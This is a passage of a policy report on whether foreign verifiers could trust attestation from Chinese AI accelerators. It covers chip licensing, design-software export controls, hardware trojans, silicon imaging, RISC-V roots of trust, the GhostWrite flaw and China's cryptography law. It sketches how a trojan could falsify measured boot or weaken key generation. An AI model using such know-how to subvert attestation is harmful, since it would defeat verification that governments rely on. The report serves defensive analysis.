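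A licensor could not require a governance feature in a chip that a Chinese company already makes under a perpetual licence. It could require one in a new licence, which would matter most to a company like Cambricon and least to Huawei. The licensor would then have to check whether the chipmaker had complied. Arm normally requires holders of an architecture licence to pass its compatibility tests, but these check how a core executes instructions. They do not show who holds the chip's signing keys or whether its firmware reports accurately.

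A licensor could block some parts that would help with attestation, such as an encrypting PCIe controller or a future version of Arm's CCA. It could not stop a chipmaker from adding attestation itself. Hygon did so after losing access to new AMD designs, and Huawei's virtCCA already imitates most of CCA on processors that lack it.

How much a licensor can help inspect a chip depends on the type of licence. A company that sold a finished core has the original design and could lend it to a laboratory to compare with photographs of the chip. The comparison could reveal changes to the core, but not to the boot ROM or key storage that the chipmaker added elsewhere. Under an architecture licence, Arm has no original design to lend because Huawei designed the circuits.

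Arm can help more with software. It describes its reference software for CCA as open to outside audit. Huawei could use this public code to build the RMM, the program that keeps confidential virtual machines apart, and publish its changes. A verifier could then rebuild the program and compare its hash with the one in the Kunpeng token. Huawei would have to agree to this, because it supplies the RMM for its processors.

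## Does foreign chip-design software create a risk of hidden circuits?

An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and engineers place almost none of them by hand. They describe what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout that a factory can make. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software. Synopsys and Cadence also license circuit designs, and Siemens EDA is based in the United States but owned by Germany's Siemens. A malicious tool could in principle add circuits that the engineers didn't specify, and if it added them to the root of trust, the chip's attestations could be false.

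### From code to layout

A digital chip goes through roughly these steps:

1. Engineers write code in a language such as Verilog and add bought-in blocks. One line might say that the signal "match" is 1 only if two 256-bit hashes are equal.
2. Simulation software runs the code against test cases.
3. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, a list of small standard circuits called cells and the connections between them. The line about hashes becomes 256 or so cells that each compare a pair of bits, plus more cells that combine the results.
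4. Other tools add circuits that nobody wrote, such as amplifiers for the clock signal and the scan chains through which the factory tests the finished chip.
5. Placement and routing software gives each cell a position and draws the wires.
6. Sign-off tools check the timing, the power supply and the factory's rules.
7. The factory, or foundry, receives the layout file and makes the chip.

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to the circuit. In this example, one extra cell would be enough:

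accept = match OR trigger

The chip now accepts a wrong hash whenever the rare condition "trigger" occurs. An engineer or the supplier of a purchased block could add this circuit in step 1, a tool could add it in steps 3 to 5, or the foundry could add it in step 7. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) notes that a foundry receives almost everything from the designer, including a layout from which it can recover the netlist, and that the designer has little control over a foundry abroad.

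Designers have a good defence against a dishonest synthesis tool. Equivalence-checking software compares the code with the netlist for every possible input, and it would report that the two disagree when "match" is 0 and "trigger" is 1. Another check compares the layout with the netlist. A vendor that supplied all these tools could make the checks miss the change, but a design team can buy the checking tools from a competitor. Neither check detects an extra condition that is already in the code. For design blocks bought from other companies, *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021) uses machine learning to look for trojans.

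A design tool made to insert hidden circuits would also have to identify the security block in a customer's unfamiliar code and change it without causing timing errors. If one customer found the change, the vendor could lose all its other customers. An intelligence agency might find it easier to tamper with a single customer's copy of the software.

### Which steps still use American tools

In July 2025, MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* put the three companies' combined share of China's chip-design software (EDA) market at more than 70%. TrendForce estimated that China supplied just over 10% of its own EDA software in 2024. Kharon, a research firm that follows sanctions, quotes Stewart Randall as saying that every chip design company he had met in a decade in China used Synopsys or Cadence.

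Empyrean, a Beijing company, is the leading Chinese supplier of chip-design software. The summary of its annual report, *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026), says its products cover 80% of the main types of tool for digital chips, after four additions in 2025.

| Task | Empyrean tool | Foundry certification |
|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | Hima Sim (new) | None listed |
| Synthesis | None named | None listed |
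| Placement and routing | None named | None listed |
| Timing sign-off | Hima Time (new) | None listed |
| Power sign-off | Hima EMIR (new); Patron for individual transistors | 14 nm for Patron |
| Physical verification | Argus SoC (new); Argus DRC/LVS | 28 nm for Argus DRC/LVS |
| Simulation of transistor circuits | ALPS | 8, 5 and 4 nm |

Software creates most of the circuit in the two tasks that have no named tool. Empyrean may have tools for them that the summary leaves out, and other Chinese companies also work on them. The certifications for ALPS probably come from Samsung, which sells processes with those names, so they are weak evidence that ALPS is ready for a Chinese factory. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that Empyrean had bought about 7.78% of S2C, which makes systems for testing designs before manufacture, to help fill gaps in its range of digital design tools.

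Empyrean is still small. Its 2025 revenue was 1.32 billion yuan, while *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025) forecast that China's EDA market would reach 22.2 billion yuan in 2026.

Huawei has had to rely on foreign tools less than most. In 2023 it said it had developed design tools with Chinese partners for processes of 14 nanometres and above. The Ascend chips need finer processes, and it is unknown which software Huawei uses to design them. It could be using old copies of American tools, newer Chinese ones or a mixture.

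Some Chinese start-ups use hacked copies of American chip-design software, according to Kharon. These copies may be a bigger trojan risk than the official versions, because somebody has already altered them and users can no longer verify them with the vendor's signature. Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2015, when Chinese developers downloaded unofficial copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, that secretly added malicious code to the iPhone apps built with them.

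### The export controls, and 34 days without updates

The US began restricting design software for the most advanced chips in August 2022, with controls on tools for gate-all-around transistors, a newer structure than the one in 7-nanometre chips. In December 2024 it extended the restrictions to software for packaging several dies together and for multipatterning, which draws fine features in several passes. Chinese foundries need multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips with their older equipment.

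Under a broader rule, exporters need a licence for any US-controlled design software if they know that the customer will use it for an advanced-node chip to be made in China, according to a June 2026 briefing by the industry's trade group, the ESD Alliance (2026). For processors, "advanced-node" generally means 16/14 nanometres or below, so the rule covers a 7-nanometre Ascend made at SMIC. Exports to companies on the Entity List, which include Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon, need a licence whatever the use.

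In late May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent letters to all three big vendors of chip-design software. Such letters normally name particular customers, but Cadence's required a licence for a wide class of design software whenever any party to the sale was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). The bureau cited the risk of military use. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports.

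Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) traces the lifting of the ban to talks in London in early June, a call between the two presidents, and a Chinese statement on 27 June about the agreed framework. Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that the Bureau had rescinded the restrictions in its letter of 29 May, and that it was working to restore its customers' access. The older rules remained in place, so the formal restrictions on the three chipmakers on the Entity List changed little.

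Copies already installed in China kept working during those weeks, but Kirkland & Ellis note that the letters barred updates, patches and other services. A team near the end of a project on a familiar process could probably finish, but one starting on a new process would have more difficulty, because the foundry revises its rules as the process matures and the sign-off tools need files that match those rules. Without the right files, the team might send a layout that the foundry rejects or that produces many faulty chips. It would also have to work around any bugs in its version of the software.

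Even installed copies could eventually stop working. Design software often needs a time-limited key, and since December 2024 the US has explicitly applied the same export controls to these keys as to the software they unlock.

American vendors are still interested in China despite the controls. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) reports that Synopsys, which is building a chip-design model with OpenAI, is exploring similar tools for the Chinese market with Chinese AI labs. Ravi Subramanian, the Synopsys executive behind the plan, said that companies now have to complete a chip design in less than a year. A 34-day interruption would take up about a tenth of that time. An AI model that writes circuit code would also be another place where a trojan could enter the design.

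The US government revised its chip controls again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster lists four main changes, none of which is a new licence requirement for sending design software to China.

### What researchers have built

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which examines how vulnerable standard-cell libraries are to trojans, cites three of the best-known demonstrations.

In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that a trojan need not add any circuit. In a design modelled on Intel's random-number generator, they changed only the doping of a few transistors, the impurities that set how the silicon conducts. The shapes and wires stayed the same, and the output still passed standard randomness tests, but an attacker could guess it. A2, a 2016 paper, describes a real processor manufactured with a tiny analogue trojan that stored a little charge each time a certain wire switched.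 When the wire switched often enough in a short time, the trojan gave an ordinary program full control. A third group added a trojan to a finished layout and had the chip made, which is roughly what a dishonest foundry would do.

These were academic experiments, and no design tool is publicly known to have secretly added a trojan to a commercial chip. Such a trojan would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it sounds.

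Ordinary testing is a poor way to look for a hidden trojan. If one particular 64-bit value triggers the trojan, a laboratory trying a billion random values per second would need about 585 years on average to hit it. *COVERT* (2026) tries to improve the odds for chips bought on the open market by provoking unusual events inside the processor, but a statistical search cannot prove that a chip has no trojan.

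### Comparing the silicon with the layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) provides the best public evidence on direct inspection. The study used four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. A red team made small changes to the layout files, as stand-ins for trojans, so the files no longer matched the chips. A blue team then had to find every difference without knowing what the changes were or where they had been made.

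The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. It photographed this layer with an electron microscope, joined the pictures, and used software to compare each cell with the layout.

All About Circuits reports that the comparison found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%, with 500 false alarms in total. It worked best on the three older processes and was weaker on subtle changes in the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers thought a better detection algorithm could help. The comparison covered only the area filled with standard cells, so a similar check of a root of trust would need another way to examine its boot ROM and eFuses.

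The study leaves open whether the method reaches 7 nanometres, the class of process on which TSMC made the original Ascend 910. The cells there are roughly a quarter as tall as at 28 nanometres, so the microscope needs pixels a quarter as wide, and 16 times as many of them, to show the same detail. Take a large die of 450 square millimetres and a microscope that records 10 million pixels per second:

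20 nm pixels: 1.1 × 10¹² pixels, about 31 hours

5 nm pixels: 1.8 × 10¹³ pixels, about 21 days

Three weeks of microscope time is feasible for a government. The harder problems are probably thinning such a large die evenly and telling real changes from noise. Inspectors could image only the security block, which would take little more than an hour of microscope time if the block covered one square millimetre. But they would miss a trojan elsewhere on the die that bypassed the block.

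The method also can't find a trojan that came from a design tool or a bought-in block, even with better microscopes. It compares the chip with the layout, so it can catch a foundry that changed the design, but this kind of trojan would be in both. To find it, somebody has to compare the layout with the netlist, and the netlist with code that people have read.

### Suspicion in both directions

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a reduced-performance GPU made for the Chinese market. The US had restricted H20 exports in April and had just agreed to let sales resume. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

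Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its security chief, David Reber, argued against building in kill switches because hackers could find and use them.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia's denial gave outsiders no way to check. The H100, a close relative of the H20, has undocumented register fields, but these are far from being a backdoor. The Chinese worry about future chips has a firmer basis, because the ESD Alliance's June 2026 briefing still listed traceability among the subjects of bipartisan US export-control bills.

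Foreign governments have the opposite fear about Chinese hardware. The most famous allegation is Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. The alleged chip was also an extra part on a board, which is easier to find than a change inside a chip.

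### When the root of trust itself is false

A trojan in the root of trust could falsify attestation without breaking any signature. In measured boot, for example, the altered circuit could detect one specific firmware image and record the hash of the official image instead. The chip would sign this hash with its genuine key, so the checks on the certificate chain, the nonce and the reference value would all pass.

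A weakened random-number generator could be just as damaging. If a chip generates its own secret but can produce only 2³² different values, an attacker can derive the public key for each value until one matches the key in the chip's certificate. At a million attempts per second, this takes at most 72 minutes. The attacker can then forge reports without the chip.

A trojan that a foreign design tool inserts into a chip is mainly a danger to the Chinese side. A Chinese maker that wanted to deceive a foreign verifier would hardly need one, since it controls the root certificate and the firmware. But the trojan would also hurt the verifier, because if Beijing suspected that an American agency could forge reports from Ascend chips, it could dismiss any report that showed a violation. Both sides therefore need a way to inspect the circuit.

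| Option | What it can catch | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check the netlist and layout with another vendor's tools | Changes by one design tool | Extra licences; misses trojans in the code |
| Image randomly chosen chips | Changes by the foundry | Destroys the chips; needs a trusted layout |
| Let inspectors read the code and repeat the design checks | Functions hidden by the maker | Exposes trade secrets; needs months of expert work |
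| Harden the layout | Makes changes at the foundry harder | Works only for new chips; probably costs some area and speed |
| Search for rare behaviour in finished chips | Some trojans in chips already sold | Cannot show that a chip is clean |

*TroLLoc* (2024) combines two ways of hardening a layout. The designer leaves little free space where a foundry could put extra cells, and adds logic that works correctly only with a secret key, so the foundry cannot easily tell what the circuit does.

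The first option in the table is the cheapest for a Chinese designer, and it does not require China to replace American software completely, because finding trojans depends more on a trustworthy checker than on a trustworthy synthesis tool. Empyrean's verification tools could check a Synopsys tool's output, at least on processes that Empyrean's tools support.

A foreign verifier needs the second and third options together, but Huawei would be reluctant to show anyone the full design of its best accelerator. Huawei could reveal less by putting the root of trust in a small separate chip made on a 40- or 65-nanometre process. Inspectors could examine that chip's whole design, and Puschner and colleagues' method already works well at those process sizes. The chip would still depend on the accelerator for accurate measurements, so inspectors would also have to examine the circuits that connect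 the two.

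## Can RISC-V supply a root of trust without a foreign licence?

RISC-V is an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley. RISC-V International, an association in Switzerland, now maintains it. As 苏, 何 and colleagues point out in *龙蜥社区 RISC-V 可信计算技术实践白皮书* (a white paper from the OpenAnolis Linux community on trusted computing with RISC-V), anyone may design, make and sell RISC-V chips without paying for a licence. A Chinese maker therefore needs no agreement like Huawei's with Arm, and no supplier can withdraw permission to use the instruction set.

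As with an Arm architecture licence, the maker still has to design or buy a core, and a core's designer may keep the design secret.

RISC-V is much easier to use in a small security processor than in a server's main processor, which has to run customers' existing software. 苏 and colleagues describe how makers added so many different extensions to RISC-V that a program built for one chip might not run on another. A common profile called RVA23 has addressed this problem since 2024. The problem doesn't affect a security processor, because it runs only its maker's firmware.

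A root of trust also doesn't need much speed. A hashing circuit that handles 100 megabytes per second can measure a 16-megabyte firmware image in 0.16 seconds. Huawei seems to consider RISC-V adequate for this purpose, since its HSM almost certainly has a RISC-V core.

### How RISC-V can hide a chip secret

RISC-V has three main privilege levels: user mode for applications, supervisor mode for operating systems, and machine mode for the most trusted firmware. Only machine mode is mandatory, so a very small core can leave out the others (Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025, *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains*).

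Physical memory protection (PMP), the optional feature that Huawei lists for its HSM, can give each level different rights to a range of memory. Machine-mode code can also lock a rule so that even machine mode cannot change it until the core restarts. This is enough to build the step that DICE depends on:

1. The boot code derives the new secret for the next firmware.
2. It writes a PMP rule that forbids all access to the chip secret's address, and locks the rule.
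3. It starts the firmware. If the firmware tries to read the chip secret, the core refuses.

PMP restricts only the core's own accesses. The designer must also block other routes to the secret, such as a debug port or a circuit that copies memory without using the core.

An extension called Smepmp goes further and can stop machine mode from running code in an application's memory, a common attack technique. RISC-V International's *Ratified Extensions* gives November 2021 as its approval date. The association approved a set of cryptography instructions in the same month, including some that speed up China's SM3 and SM4 algorithms and one that reads random bits. The chipmaker still has to supply the circuit that generates them.

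### The unfinished part: confidential virtual machines

For server processors, RISC-V International is developing CoVE (Confidential VM Extension), which resembles Arm's CCA. A small machine-mode program divides memory between isolated "supervisor domains". A second program, running in one domain, protects the confidential virtual machines from the host. CoVE defines commands for measuring a virtual machine, adding later measurements and obtaining attestation credentials. Sahita and colleagues also require the attestation report to state whether an outside debugger may access the domain, which a foreign verifier would want to know.

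CoVE has taken longer than its developers expected. In *Updates on RISC-V Confidential VM Extension (CoVE) and CoVE-IO*, Sahita (2024) described its software interface as nearly stable and about to enter public review. The 2025 white paper set a target of ratification, the final approval, by the third quarter of that year. But according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*, the architecture committee was still reviewing supervisor domains in November 2025.

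In mid-2026, the CoVE working group was extended for another year by 19 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*. That August, the organisation's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* listed neither CoVE nor supervisor domains.

A chipmaker could build on the draft, but the chip might not quite match the final standard. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* explains that a specification can still change in small ways while it is "stable" and becomes very hard to change only once it is frozen. This doesn't delay a root of trust, which needs PMP and a few cryptographic circuits but no virtual machines.

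### Open designs that a maker could copy

Several groups have published security hardware or software built on RISC-V. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip with a RISC-V core, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton has manufactured it. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a smaller block meant to go inside a processor or accelerator. Keystone, from Berkeley, and Penglai, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are software frameworks for isolated programs called enclaves. Keystone works with standard PMP, which allows a few dozen rules at most. Penglai adds hardware so that one machine can protect many more enclaves.

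| Building block | What it adds to secure boot | What it adds to attestation |
|---|---|---|
| PMP and Smepmp | Protect the boot code's memory | Hide the chip secret after start-up |
| CoVE (unratified in August 2026) | Little; relies on the platform's own secure boot | Reports on confidential virtual machines |
| OpenTitan | Boot ROM that checks signed firmware | Device keys and certificates |
| Caliptra | Checks and measures the host chip's firmware | DICE keys and signed measurements |
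| Keystone | Little; needs a root of trust beneath it | Signed report on an enclave and the software that guards it |
| Penglai | Little; needs a root of trust beneath it | Similar reports for many enclaves |

For an Ascend or Cambricon chip, Caliptra is the closest fit because it sits on the same die as the circuits it reports on. We have not checked the latest versions of the four published designs, which may do more than the table shows.

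### What Chinese companies have built

Alibaba has the longest public record with RISC-V. Its chip unit, T-Head, designs the XuanTie family of cores and published the source code of some of them after Alibaba promised an open-source series in 2021 (Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New Server Chips to Optimize Cloud Computing Services* (2021)). In the same month as that promise, Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group released the T1, a security chip with RISC-V XuanTie processors that signs data from connected devices (Pandaily's *AntChain releases first self developed blockchain security chip the T1* (2021)).

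The PRoT810 is a more ambitious security chip for servers. A condensed version of Alibaba Cloud's own account describes what happens when a server with this chip gets power:

1. The PRoT810 starts first, while the main processor and the BMC wait.
2. It measures the firmware of both and compares it with the expected values.
3. If the firmware matches, the server starts. If not, the chip restores a protected copy.
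4. While the server runs, the chip blocks unauthorised writes to the firmware and regularly asks other components for their own attestations.

Alibaba Cloud built the PRoT810 chip on a XuanTie core but does not say which one. The core is probably RISC-V, though some older XuanTie cores use a different instruction set. The chip supports secure boot and DICE, and each chip receives its own identity certificate at manufacture. Alibaba Cloud says it has put the design into products with Intel and AMD processors.

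The PRoT810 shows that a Chinese company can build most of a root of trust itself. It would help a foreign verifier less, because Alibaba Cloud designs the chip, writes its boot code, signs its firmware and owns the servers. The PRoT810 also sits on the server board, outside the accelerator, so it can get a report from an accelerator only if that accelerator can attest.

苏 and colleagues, some of whom work for the server maker Inspur, write that separate TPM chips for RISC-V machines are still at an early commercial stage, so developers mostly work with emulators. Researchers have also built a TPM in firmware, which runs in machine mode and is protected by PMP.

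KTrusted, the product described in the white paper, keeps checking the host's Linux kernel after start-up but does not check an accelerator's firmware. It can run these checks at random intervals, which makes it harder for an attacker to change the kernel and restore it between checks. KTrusted supports the SM algorithms and can use a Caliptra-compatible security module, but installing it still requires a TPM or its Chinese counterpart.

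### GhostWrite

苏 and colleagues argue that RISC-V's openness rules out undocumented instructions, hidden backdoors and malicious logic. Tests on real chips contradict at least the claim about undocumented instructions.

*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) ran the same short, random programs on eight RISC-V processor models from three companies. Processors that follow the same specification should give the same results, so the researchers investigated any model whose results differed from the majority's. They found several undocumented instructions and four serious flaws. They did not need source code, which the makers had published for only two of the eight models.

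The worst flaw, GhostWrite, affects T-Head's XuanTie C910 and C920. Normally, when a program writes to memory, the processor translates the address through a table that the operating system controls, so the program can reach only its own memory. Faulty vector instructions (which process many numbers at once) skip this translation and write straight to physical memory. A program with no special rights can therefore change the table and read any memory. Thomas and colleagues used the flaw to take over machine mode, so on these chips an attacker could probably also overwrite the software that protects a Keystone enclave.

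T-Head learned of the flaw in February 2024, according to *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024), an announcement from the German research centre CISPA. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* reported that T-Head had reproduced the attack but had not commented on a fix. No update was available when CISPA published the flaw that August.

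Intel and AMD can repair some processor flaws by updating microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip. The XuanTie cores have no equivalent, so the only defence was to turn off the vector instructions, which slowed some work by up to 77%. Jenkins (2024), then at the American chip company Rivos, submitted a patch in *riscv* that adds GhostWrite to the processor flaws listed in Linux. Linux has turned off the vector instructions on affected chips since version 6.14. It is unknown whether T-Head has corrected the circuit in newer C910s and C920s.

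GhostWrite would be much less dangerous in a security processor, which doesn't need vector instructions and shouldn't run untrusted programs. But the abstract of the FOSDEM talk *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?* reports design flaws and strong side channels even in simple RISC-V processors. One of T-Head's smaller cores, the C906, has a flaw that lets any program freeze it, and CISPA found no workable defence.

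### What the instruction set leaves out

RISC-V defines only the processor's instructions and the PMP rules in Huawei's HSM. Huawei had to design or buy the rest, including the random number generator and the eFuses. Huawei says the HSM in its Kunpeng processors resists side-channel and fault-injection attacks. This protection comes from careful circuit design and has little to do with the choice between RISC-V and Arm.

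A RISC-V designer also needs a factory and the same EDA tools as everyone else. Alibaba's fastest XuanTie core, the C950, is reportedly made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process (Electronics For You's *Alibaba unveiled its latest server-class CPU, targeting AI agents*). A separate security chip can avoid depending on a foreign factory because it works well on older processes that Chinese factories have mastered. A security block inside an accelerator has to use the same process as the accelerator.

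### Could both sides trust the same open design?

An open root of trust is attractive when two governments distrust each other, because Chinese and foreign engineers could read the same source code, run their own tests and dispute any line. Neither side would have to accept a design from the other that it couldn't inspect. Publication would also help an owner look for weaknesses, but a sound design should stay secure when everything except the keys is public.

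The difficulty is showing that a particular chip matches the code. Thomas and colleagues found that the C910 on sale differs from the source T-Head released. They concluded that an existing tool could not have found GhostWrite from that source, either because the flaw is absent from the published code or because the tool never tries the right instructions. The difference need not be malicious, since companies often keep improving a design after they publish a version. But anyone who had approved the C910 on the basis of its source would have reviewed a different design from the one sold.

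Open licences of this kind usually let a maker change the design without publishing the changes. A verifier would therefore need evidence for each of these links:

- The maker used the exact version of the source that both sides reviewed. Inspectors could repeat the translation into a netlist or check the result with independent tools.
- The silicon matches the layout. Imaging can test this, most reliably on older processes.
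- The boot ROM holds the reviewed code. Anyone can compile the source and compare it with bits read from a sample chip.
- The closed parts are sound. Even OpenTitan depends on some factory-specific circuits, such as fuse memory, whose designs are not public.
- The fuses are set correctly on every chip, with debugging locked and the right key hash installed.
- The root of trust really controls the accelerator and measures its firmware before it runs.

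The first four links concern the design, so inspectors could test them on samples as long as the maker did not change the chip. The fuses differ from chip to chip, and the last link depends on how the maker connected the block to the rest of the accelerator.

An open-source design also does not stop a maker that holds the only root key from certifying false devices. To prevent this, both governments would have to witness the key provisioning, or each sign the chip's public key.

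### Proposals in Washington to restrict RISC-V

Some American politicians see RISC-V mainly as a way for China to escape export controls. In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to act, and one proposal was to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but warned that restrictions could hurt American companies in the international groups that write the standard. We have not searched for later decisions, so we do not know the status of these proposals in late 2026.

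Cooperation had not stopped by August 2025, when engineers from Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped write Sahita's white paper, alongside engineers from Intel, IBM and Qualcomm. In January 2026, RISC-V International's journal still listed PLCT, a Chinese laboratory, among its testing partners.

A restriction would come too late to deny China a RISC-V root of trust, because the parts it needs have been public since 2021 and Chinese companies already have cores that use them. A restriction could slow Chinese work on CoVE or push Chinese companies towards their own version. It might also discourage foreign engineers from examining Chinese cores and writing fixes for them, as CISPA and Jenkins did with GhostWrite. Foreign verifiers would then know less about the chips they had to trust.

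## Could a foreign verifier check an attestation made under China's cryptography rules?

A Chinese root of trust could sign its reports with any public algorithm, but a maker that sells to Chinese banks, ministries or power companies has good reason to use China's own, as Hygon's DCU certificates already do. For most data centres, the maker's control of the keys is a bigger problem for a foreign verifier than Chinese law, although the law regulates cryptography closely enough that a verifier might expect to be unable to check such a signature or to be refused the data it needs.

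### What the law requires

The Cryptography Law took effect in January 2020, and NPC Observer's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the original text as still current. The law divides cryptography into three classes, according to China Daily's English translation, *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019). Core and common cryptography protect state secrets and are themselves state secrets. Commercial cryptography protects all other information, and anyone may use it.

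Systems that store or process state secrets must use one of the two secret classes of cryptography for encryption or authentication. If accelerators in a military data centre signed their reports with a secret algorithm, a foreign verifier could not even check that the signatures were mathematically valid. This is the clearest case in which Chinese law would block verification, although such a site would probably refuse inspectors anyway.

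The State Council's *商用密码管理条例* (Commercial Cryptography Regulations, revised 2023) set out the detailed rules for commercial cryptography. How much they require depends on the user and the product.

| User or product | Rule |
|---|---|
| Most companies and individuals | Free to choose; the state encourages certified products |
| Products on an official list of critical network and security equipment | Must pass testing and certification before sale |
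| Networks under the state's graded protection scheme | Must use commercial cryptography as their grade requires |
| Critical information infrastructure that the law requires to use commercial cryptography | Certified products, state-reviewed algorithms and a yearly assessment |

The Regulations do not name SM2 or any other algorithm, but they require the state to review the algorithms, protocols and key management used in critical infrastructure. In practice this favours the SM algorithms. *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, by King & Wood Mallesons lawyers 傅, 周 and 谭, warns that foreign products may fail an assessment because most use algorithms that don't match Chinese standards. It adds that similar duties apply to networks at grade three and above.

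Critical infrastructure includes communications, energy, finance, e-government, the defence industry and any other facility whose failure could seriously endanger national security. A large AI data centre could qualify, but it is unknown how many do. The duty falls on the data centre's operator, so it affects a chipmaker mainly through what its customers ask for.

The State Cryptography Administration approves the testing laboratories, and the market regulator approves the bodies that issue certificates. The Administration's rules for laboratories, *商用密码检测机构管理办法* (2023), let foreign-invested companies apply if they also meet China's foreign-investment laws. The rules therefore allow a laboratory to have foreign owners, but the Chinese government would still decide whether to license it.

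### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Rules specifically for critical infrastructure took effect on 1 August 2025. Under the State Cryptography Administration's *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), a new facility cannot start operating until its cryptography passes an assessment, and operators that refuse to correct violations face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. On 20 November 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft standard that would turn these duties into technical requirements, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

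The rules for AI chips have so far been less strict. The voluntary CSAC standard, which Huawei and Cambricon helped write, requires a chip's cryptographic functions to meet at least level 1 of GM/T 0008, a Chinese standard for security chips. The tester asks for a certificate from the State Cryptography Administration's testing centre. The committee's January 2026 guide for AI chips also covers cryptography and has a basic and an enhanced level, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Network Security Standard Practice Guide* (2026).

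The government has gone further with cars. In August 2026 the industry ministry sought comments on a mandatory cryptography standard, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard on Cryptographic Application in Automobile Opens for Public Comments* (2026). The government could impose a similar standard on all accelerator makers.

### The algorithms are public

SM2, SM3 and SM4 do the same jobs as algorithms that Western chips already use. The standard numbers below come from *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), a presentation by the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, a Chinese standards body.

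| Algorithm | Use in attestation | Closest counterpart | International standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Signing reports and certificates | ECDSA on a 256-bit curve | ISO/IEC 14888-3:2018 |
| SM3 | Hashing firmware | SHA-256 | ISO/IEC 10118-3:2018 |
| SM4 | Encrypting memory or links | AES with a 128-bit key | ISO/IEC 18033-3, 2021 amendment |

A toy version of SM2 shows why checking a signature requires no secret. It replaces the points on SM2's elliptic curve with powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after 11 steps. The chip's private key is d = 3, so its public key is P = 2³ mod 23 = 8. The hash of its report is e = 5. To sign, the chip picks a random number, k = 7, and computes

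x = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13

r = (e + x) mod 11 = 7

s = (k − r × d) ÷ (1 + d) mod 11 = 2

Dividing by 4 modulo 11 means multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. The signature is the pair (7, 2). The verifier knows the report, the signature and the public key, and computes

x′ = 2ˢ × P^(r + s) mod 23 = 2² × 8⁹ mod 23 = 13

The verifier accepts the signature because (5 + 13) mod 11 = 7, which equals r. If someone changed the report so that its hash became 6, the result would be 8 and the check would fail. Real SM2 works the same way with 256-bit numbers, which are far too large for anyone to find the private key d by trial.

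To check an SM2 signature, a foreign verifier has to know which identity string the chip used. The signer hashes that string and its public key together with the message, so a genuine signature will fail the check if the verifier uses the wrong string.

Free software for all three algorithms is easy to find. OpenSSL, a library used across the internet, has included them since 2018. *HI-SM4* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes an SM4 program for Hygon's DCU that encrypts up to 731 gigabits per second with a single key.

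Support in communication standards is more mixed. The TPM 2.0 specification and SPDM from version 1.2 have code numbers for all three algorithms, but individual chips need not support them. For TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, IETF's *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (2021) explains how to use the SM algorithms but states that the IETF does not endorse this use. The lack of endorsement hardly matters for attestation, because a verifier can check an SM2-signed report whether it arrives over an ordinary TLS connection or on a memory stick.

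### A report arrives from a Chinese data centre

Suppose an inspector in Geneva sends a nonce to a data centre in Guizhou and receives a report signed with SM2 by a Hygon DCU. Hygon's checking function needs only the report, the expected nonce and the chip's certificates, so the inspector can run it offline on an ordinary laptop.

After comparing the nonces, the program checks that Hygon's root certificate has a valid signature from its own key. This catches a damaged file but doesn't prove that the certificate is Hygon's, because anyone can create a self-signed root certificate. The inspector should therefore get the root's fingerprint from a separate source, such as an annex to the agreement between the two governments.

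The table lists what else the inspector needs and compares the DCU with an Ascend chip. It is unknown whether Ascend signs its reports with SM2.

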